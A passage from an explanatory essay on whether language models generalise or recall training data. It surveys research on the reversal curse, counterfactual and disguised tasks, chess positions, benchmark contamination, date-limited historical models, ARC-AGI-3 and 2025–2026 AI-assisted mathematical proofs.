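Later researchers reduced the problem by changing the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, so the example above would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". With the same amount of compute, these models did far better on reversed questions than standard ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different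 training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. These methods make the reverse link useful during training, so they do not show that a standard model can infer it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Before their work on storage capacity, discussed above, Allen-Zhu and Li studied how a model stores a fact. In a 2023 paper in the same *Physics of Language Models* series, they trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as where someone was born, and tested them on the other half.

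When each person had a single biography, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only about 10 per cent of the new questions. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts as the single biography but in different words and sentence orders, it answered about 97 per cent.

The results differed because the models learned to rely on different cues. A model trained on only one biography per person could predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birthday and the university, but a question gives only the name. Varying the order of the sentences made those other cues unreliable, and when Allen-Zhu and Li examined the internal states of the model trained this way, they found that it had attached the facts to the name.

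They also gave varied biographies to only some of the people. This raised accuracy for the others, who still had one biography each, from about 4 to about 87 per cent. The model had apparently learned a general way of storing facts about people and applied it to those described in only one wording. But according to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li independently found that models trained from scratch failed completely on reversed questions, even with varied training text.

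### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Chatbots often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch to see whether such steps help on problems outside the training data. The problems used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so LOVE becomes YBIR. The other moves each letter one place to the right and the last letter to the front, so YBIR becomes RYBI.

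The models were almost perfect on combinations of operations that were in their training data. They almost always failed on a new combination, even if its component operations had appeared in other combinations during training. They also failed on strings slightly longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes a model wrote the wrong steps and still reached the right answer, because shifting letters along the alphabet and changing their positions in the string give the same result in either order. A small amount of fine-tuning on the new kind of problem largely fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as extending the range of familiar problems rather than teaching the model to reason.

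Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied that the models were too small to support conclusions about reasoning in general. The main one had four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers, whereas the largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288. He also pointed out that reasoning in a useful model includes choosing between approaches and noticing mistakes, which these puzzles hardly require. The narrow training data may matter as much as the models' size. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn how operations combine in general, while a web corpus contains thousands of procedures in many combinations. The study still shows that a model can write out correct-looking steps without having learned a general procedure.

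### Conclusions that no training example states

Even very small models can extend a pattern to cases they have not seen. Wang and colleagues invented a language in which every word of type M comes before a word of type N, and every word of type P before a word of type Q. Each type had 50 words. The researchers kept about a fifth of the 5,000 possible pairs out of training. Within about 1,000 updates, one model learned to give nearly all its probability to the right type of word in the unseen pairs.

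They also gave the models artificial "words", lists of numbers lying between the average M and the average P. The models predicted N after those nearer M and Q after those nearer P, so they had learned something about regions that no word occupied. After up to 500,000 updates on the same data, the larger models lost some of this ability. The largest no longer predicted N even after the average M.

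A nearest-neighbour generator could pass this test if it treated all M words as similar. The model had to learn this similarity, because nothing in the data labels the types. Its performance later declined because it was trained on the same few sentences for far longer than a commercial model would be.

In a harder test, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024, *Connecting the Dots*) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distances from "City 50337", which was Paris, to various known cities. The statements never named Paris or gave any other information about it. The researchers left out nearby cities so that the model could not succeed just by naming a neighbour. They then asked the model about City 50337 without putting any of the distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. The model could often identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, such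 as which country it is in.

Distances from three well-placed cities are enough in principle to fix a point on the globe, but the fine-tuned model need not have done this geometry. GPT-3.5's original training data contained a great deal about Paris, probably including its distance of about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo. The model could reduce its loss on many of the new statements at once by treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris. That is still an inference from scattered evidence, because the new statements give only distances, and retrieving them would not identify the city.

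In other experiments, a model trained on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether a coin was biased. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function, it could write a definition of the function and compute its inverse. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them, the opposite of what Berglund and colleagues found with reversed facts. However, GPT-3.5 failed on many of the more complicated functions, and GPT-4 did better but still made mistakes.

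A model can work out that a city is Paris but cannot reverse a sentence it was trained on. This is probably because identifying the city helps it predict the training statements, while learning to reverse a sentence does not help it predict that sentence. If so, models tend to learn hidden structure when it lowers the loss on the training data, and often miss it otherwise.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

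Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case where a model can predict well without finding the underlying law. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on millions of simulated sequences of planetary motion, using next-token prediction, as in a language model. The model predicted a planet's later positions almost perfectly from the start of an orbit it had not seen, so it could not have been looking up a stored orbit.

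Kepler could also predict planetary positions, from the shapes of their orbits, before Newton explained the orbits by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like this law by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. Many different laws fit so few examples, so the model's outputs for other cases depend on assumptions from its first training. If those assumptions were Newtonian, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly in those cases.

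The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One formula contained the sine of the reciprocal of a sine. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from predictions based on the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the failure.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model that sees only positions can't be expected to know the full size of the force. But the force should still point towards the sun, and along a single orbit, where the masses stay the same, it should fall with the square of the distance. The model did not get this right either. It seems to have learned ways of continuing orbits that work for positions but don't carry over to forces.

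The researchers also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a few force values in the prompt and asked them to predict the rest. These models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, yet their predictions did not follow it. This tests whether a model recognises when a known law applies, which is a different problem from discovering one.

Vafa and colleagues judge a model by what it does after further training. Other researchers have looked directly inside models and found structure, such as the algorithm one small model learned for modular addition and the board positions another learned from Othello moves. A model might contain structure that a little fine-tuning fails to use. So the orbit result shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned a usable law, but it doesn't rule out that the model contains some trace of one.

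### Models that have read nothing after a set date

Artificial data are tidy but lack the variety of human writing. Researchers can keep that variety by training a model only on text from before a set date and testing it on what came later. Asking an ordinary chatbot to pretend that it's 1913 is no substitute. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52 per cent gap between its behaviour and real ignorance.

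Economists built many of the early date-limited models so that they could test forecasts fairly. One family has a new version for every year from 1999 to 2024, according to the overview in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918. The largest historical models are newer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated from 1700 to 1913.

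Later text gets into these corpora when, for example, libraries stamp old books or editors add introductions. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses, and built their own list of tokens from the historical text. Their model had still learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. It had learned of both from periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

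Training a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to later knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a filter for a model with a cutoff at the end of 1999, which keeps a conversation only if someone could have written all of it before 2000. Luo and colleagues went further and allowed an answer to use only words from a given pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. The makers of talkie drew examples from etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but used Claude to grade the model's answers. An earlier version of talkie wrote listicles after this training.

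Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models about historical events and counting how often the models could add correct information to the description in the question. The figures below include these answers whether or not the model gave the right year.

| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
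| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Low figures in the last column suggest little leakage only if the model can recall what it has read, and TypewriterLM recalls just a fifth of the earlier events. For talkie, 0.9 per cent is about nine of 1,025 events, but its makers say it knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. The test also can't detect leaked ideas that aren't tied to an event, such as a later theory or moral attitude.

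These models have so far shown only modest reasoning. TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, though Luo and colleagues call this evidence of "nontrivial reasoning capability". Their results on a test of everyday common sense are more informative. They removed questions that needed modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite some of the rest in nineteenth-century prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. If the rewriting had only made the questions easier or harder, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Both models therefore depended partly on how closely the wording resembled their training text, as the retrieval view predicts, although Qwen3-4B still scored well above guessing in the unfamiliar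 style.

Programming is a more striking test, because nobody in 1930 had seen a programming language. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. The models solved a few problems and improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The researchers take this as a hint that talkie understands inverse functions. But they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded, and a model could change one sign by luck in that many attempts.

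### Could such a model make a later discovery?

In February 2026, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a much harder test, which is to train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets for talkie, including the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

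In the relativity test, the model would only have to complete the theory if its corpus included Einstein's papers. By 1911, he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Leakage is also much more damaging in this test than in a test of ordinary knowledge, because a single misdated textbook could contain the answer.

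*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis, by the developer of GPT-1900. According to Luo and colleagues, that model learned to answer questions from text that modern models wrote freely, so even an impressive answer from it would be hard to trust. No date-limited model has yet passed an uncontaminated version of the test, but current ones are so weak that their failure is weak evidence of what a stronger one could do.

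Smaller discoveries are easier to test. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) trained models on data with different proportions of "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once. If many facts in a sample occur only once, the sample probably misses many other true facts. The study tested whether the models could produce exact results in materials science and gene regulation that appeared after their training data ended. It concludes that the share of monofacts is a key influence on how many of these results the models find. Earlier theory had linked this share to fabricated answers. A model that gives some probability to statements it has never seen can produce false statements as well as new discoveries.

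### From small models to large ones

A success in a small model shows that this kind of training can produce an ability. A failure in a small model applies to leading models only if they share its cause. The reversal curse probably applies to leading models for facts they have read in only one order, since its likely cause is next-token prediction itself and making GPT-3 larger did not help. A leading model may have read most facts in both orders, which would hide the weakness. The failures on letter puzzles are weaker evidence about leading models, because leading models differ from those tiny ones in the respects most likely to matter.

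Researchers can also test leading models in artificial worlds. *Unsatz* (2026) gave nine models 80 such worlds, each governed by hidden rules, and let them run experiments to work out the rules. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven each solved between 17 and 24. The models are unlikely to have solved invented worlds by recalling known answers, although they may still have drawn on familiar kinds of equation.

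The failures resemble the orbit result. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the model had collected enough data to fit the constants of the correct equations and pass the final tests, but it had settled on the wrong equations. When four of the models repeated 18 of the worlds with every hidden quantity included in the data, 55 of the 72 attempts still failed.

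## Tests that make recall fail

Outsiders can't control what companies train their leading models on, but they can test for recall by altering a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. A model that relies on recall should then start to fail, while a model that has learned a general method should do about as well as before. The drop in accuracy roughly measures how much the model depended on recall.

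The measure works only if the altered task is no harder than the original and the model interprets the change correctly. A small drop can also be misleading, because a model that fails both versions equally badly shows no drop, as with the code models that Djiré and colleagues tested.

### The early tests

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models 11 tasks with unusual rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries once it reaches nine. In 27 + 14, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 is carried. The left column is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which makes the answer 42 rather than the familiar base-10 answer, 41.

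GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the base:

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Carrying works the same way in every base, so a model that had fully learned it should score about the same in all of them. GPT-4 could usually count in the uncommon bases, so misunderstanding the bases explains little of the gap. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarer but closer to 10, as expected if its skill depended on how often it had seen each base in training.

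The last column suggests that GPT-4 could apply a method to most of the sums once it had seen the method used, because sixteen worked examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of other sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, who led the RAVEN study, and other colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in the 13-letter shift cipher described earlier. They kept the rule fixed and varied how probable the hidden text was as English. A coded sentence ending "a cup of gravel" should be no harder to decode than one ending "a cup of coffee", because the rule treats each letter separately. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was probable and 13 per cent when it was improbable. In their 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 92 per cent on the most probable messages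 and 47 per cent on the least probable. Training a model to reason had raised both scores without closing the gap. A model need not have stored any passage to make these mistakes, because a general sense of which words go together would produce them too.

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks, and on a disguised version of it. The disguised version replaces "pick up" with "attack" and "unstack" with "feast" but keeps the same rules, so a plan for one version also solves the other. GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an early version of o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. That is still a large drop, but a model that solves half of the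 disguised problems is not just matching words to familiar plans. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* later found that GPT-5 did about as well as a strong conventional planning program on standard problems. Disguising the problems lowered its score too, but by less than earlier studies had reported for other models.

Scores fell less on rewritten school arithmetic problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the popular public test GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones showed little difference. Apple researchers made a harsher change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by adding irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet some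 models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such details lowered the early o1 model's score by 17.5 points and the worst-affected small model's by about 65. The models had learned procedures that worked with new numbers, but which procedure they used depended partly on the wording of the problem.

### Changed rules and newer models

To test that weakness directly, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a phrase in each so that the usual method no longer applied. In one original problem, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

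DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5 to 22.7 per cent and o1's from 86.1 to 29.9. The models might have mistaken the altered phrase for a typing error, so the researchers added a notice that the problem was correct and should be read literally. The notice raised o1's score to 41.0 per cent and R1's to 26.3, so this mistake can explain only part of the drop. Some of the rest comes from how the problems were selected, because the researchers deliberately chose originals that leading models could already solve.

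Yan and colleagues did not allow alterations that only changed the numbers, because models handle those well. A model that divides 300 by 130 for cars driving apart has applied a stored procedure to the wrong problem rather than looked up an answer, as one would expect from Chollet's account of a database of programs.

Smaller models have similar trouble with an explicit new rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on problems that contradicted standard knowledge. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20, but the model used the standard order. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter one.

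Larger models from 2026 still sometimes drift from an unusual premise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked open-ended questions about imaginary changes to the world and found that answers drifted from the premise 14.5 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 35.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores on open-ended answers aren't comparable with scores on arithmetic problems, but GPT-5.5 evidently kept to the premise most of the time.

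A test can also make recall useless without changing any rule. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to pair two 20-digit numbers, so no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of the sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave commercial models random additions of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed accurate throughout. Lookup can't explain the models' correct answers, but a model that had fully learned to carry would not fail as the numbers grew longer.

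Scores fall most when models must program in unfamiliar languages. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 problems that the best models solved completely in Python. They then gave the models documentation for five obscure languages and asked them to solve the same problems in each. The best score was 11.2 per cent, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in any direction across a grid. The model had up to five attempts, with error messages after each. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, which ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks.

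Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures largely to a lack of training data. GitHub, the main public store of code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python but only 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 86 as Befunge-98. Yet the best score in Brainfuck, 6.2 per cent, was lower than the best score in the much rarer Befunge-98. The inventors of these languages also deliberately made them hard to use. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even multiplying two numbers takes carefully arranged loops. The models' success in Python shows that they know the algorithms, but not that the problems are equally difficult in the other languages.

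### Chess positions that nobody has played

In chess, researchers can estimate how familiar a position is from records of past games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves per side and discarding any position in the database. For the rest, the researchers scattered pieces at random. The models broke the rules more often as the positions became less familiar:

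| Illegal moves | Well-known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 figures use moves written as start and end squares, and the others use standard chess notation.)

The rules are the same on every board, so Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models generalise poorly. But the player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the scattered positions and only 0.4 per cent of the openings, and a player in check may only make a move that ends it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the scattered positions that began in check and 0.9 per cent of the others. At that setting, then, it followed the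 rules almost perfectly on boards unlike any in its training data, except when it was in check. The other models' illegal moves still increased on boards without a check, though by less than the table suggests.

The table is also a poor guide to which company's model is better. Claude hit the length limit on answers in 40 per cent of the scattered positions, usually because it wrote out its reasoning first, and the researchers counted those answers as illegal unless they contained a legal move. Leaving out the truncated answers reduces Claude's rate of illegal answers from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent, close to Gemini's.

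Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it knows. They base this on move quality, which they measured by how much each move worsened the player's position according to a chess engine. On this measure, reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77 per cent in the openings and 65 per cent in the scattered positions. The difference is modest, and better retrieval alone seems unlikely to explain such a large benefit in the scattered positions.

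People also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Chess experts rely on recognising common arrangements of pieces, and the study had no human players for comparison. The study argues that an unfamiliar board should make people slower and perhaps weaker, but should not make them break the rules. It cites an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols and made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. This is only indirect support, because that experiment changed the symbols rather than scattering the pieces, and its participants saw a board while the models received a line of text.

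Wu and colleagues similarly argue that people can adapt to new rules if they have enough time. If so, a fair test would compare them with models that can reason at length. GPT-5 did far better on strange chessboards when it could do so, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned at length and still failed most of the school problems that Yan and colleagues had altered.

### Contaminated tests

A model can do well on a supposedly new question because the question was in its training data. Test questions get there when companies collect copies of the test, or web pages where teachers and bloggers discuss the answers. Developers may also add similar questions during later training, sometimes on purpose. If researchers have the training data, they can search it for the test questions. Otherwise they have to look for indirect signs that the model was trained on them.

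Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three indirect methods on MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8 per cent, the search results contained a substantial part of the wording together with the correct answer. Those pages may not be in a model's training data, and the search could have missed paraphrases. They also estimate that contamination raised scores on science and technology questions by 5.4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contaminated share and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring any effect on the models.

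Next, they had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions and tested six models, all older than the current leaders. When a question described its key subjects indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent, though another table in the paper gives the fall as 11.5 points. An indirect description also adds a step to the problem, so even a model that had never seen the original might do worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2 per cent on the original wording, where guessing would give about 25, which looks more like a scoring fault than a finding about the model.

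The paper's third method was to hide one of the wrong answers and ask the model to supply it. Since many wrong answers are possible, reproducing the exact words is a sign of memorisation, and the models did so 14.2 per cent of the time on average. This figure probably includes some guesses, because anyone who sees "I only", "II only" and "both I and II" can guess that the missing option is "neither". The paper's headline figure, that 72.5 per cent of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence because it also includes partial matches and cases where the model filled in a missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do from context.

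In February 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, found more serious flaws. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tests could still accept the original programmer's solution, so a model that passes one may have seen that solution before. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score while faulty tests lower it, and the score alone doesn't show the size of either effect.

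### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, is designed to avoid these problems by using unfamiliar interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Official scores come from games the organisers have not published. People can solve every game, so the test also has the human comparison that the chess study lacked.

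When the test came out in March 2026, the best score among the leading models was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The low March scores therefore did not show a lasting limit on language models.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The 62.7 per cent came from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier moves, so it measures the model and that software together and can't be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness. It suggests that many of the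 model's failures on the standard harness came from losing track of a long game rather than from being unable to work out the rules.

Another possible explanation for the rapid improvement is that developers trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize had already seen signs of this with its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Its review of 2025 reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number without being told the code. Sharma and Chopra chose obscure programming languages partly because companies have little commercial reason to train on them, but companies can gain a reason to do so if the test becomes well known.

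Practice on similar games would not store the solutions to unpublished ones in a model's weights. A model that learns from hundreds of games how to explore the next one has generalised, though perhaps only to games of that kind. Similarly, a high score in base 9 today could mean that a model understands number bases or that its developers trained it on base 9. Testing it in base 13 would help to tell these apart, but only until developers add base 13 to the training data. Open problems in mathematics are harder to prepare for, because nobody has the answers to train on.

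## New mathematical and scientific results, 2025–2026

If a model correctly solves a problem that was still unsolved when its training ended, it cannot have copied or blended stored solutions. It may draw on stored techniques, as mathematicians do, but it has to combine them in a way that no document records.

This reasoning depends on the problem being open, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). Finding those papers was useful, but GPT-5 had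 retrieved published solutions rather than worked them out itself.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers searched more thoroughly for earlier solutions. They ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open, and human experts assessed the most promising answers. The project settled 13 problems, but eight already had solutions in the literature, and the researchers called the other five only "seemingly" new. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data and nobody recognises it. Because a literature search can never fully rule out an earlier solution, famous problems are better evidence than obscure ones. Specialists would almost certainly have heard of a solution to a famous problem.

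### Two results on Erdős problems

The first well-known problem to fall was Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved, according to Understanding AI. The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus with one short diagonal of length 1 gives five. For large n, Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid gives about

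n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. OpenAI's model found a family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the conjecture is false.

OpenAI said that a general-purpose model had produced the proof, and that outside mathematicians had checked it and written a companion paper to explain it. The proof's construction relied on algebraic number theory, which studies number systems broader than the whole numbers. Those tools were already in the literature, but nothing there suggested that they would disprove this conjecture. Most specialists believed the conjecture was true, so a model that followed the prevailing opinion in its training data would have tried to prove it.

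In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran a system on 353 open Erdős problems. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. People had posed the problems but did not guide the individual proofs. A simpler program that alternated between writing a proof and checking it also solved the nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

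Nine out of 353 is about 2.5 per cent. Some of the nine may have been easy problems that nobody had spent much time on, so the result is weaker evidence of exceptional ability than the unit-distance proof. However, the researchers also reported the failures, and without those readers could not tell how often the model was wrong.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) gives a count of 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

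OpenAI used the same unreleased model for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the September paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Saying "the model wrote it" can therefore misdescribe who contributed what, even when the paper's named author is a company.

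The October result that surprised number theorists most concerned the Riemann zeta function, which connects the whole numbers with the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … = product over all primes p of 1 / (1 − p^(−s))

The formula holds when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to complex numbers. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes occur. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes lie below x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and his formula gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimate's error grows roughly like x^θ.

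Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero has real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers. The error would then grow roughly like the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and requires only that θ be below 1. Nobody had proved even that until OpenAI's model did, in a 199-page paper it also wrote.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime. He also said that the proof used many things people had already toyed with, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This describes recombination fairly exactly, but calling the proof recombination does little to settle whether it came from generalisation or retrieval, because people who had those ideas failed to find the proof for more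 than a century.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude, the company's model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper.

Nobody can read 17 million lines, so confidence in the result rests on Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. A language model wrote most of the proof by guessing what to write next, which is unreliable, but the proof can still be sound because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow.

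The statement had to be checked as well as the proof, because if someone had defined the zeta function incorrectly, the kernel would have accepted a correct proof about some other function. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a version of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that version. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof itself. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

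Alpöge also claimed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These describe primes that follow a pattern, such as those ending in 7. Keating calls the generalisation vastly more important. The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on both. On the day of the release, he reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that independent checkers had accepted all five main theorems in the file, including the one for Dirichlet L-functions, though some of his runs had not yet finished. The evidence for the generalisation is therefore good, but the communities have not certified it as they did the original.

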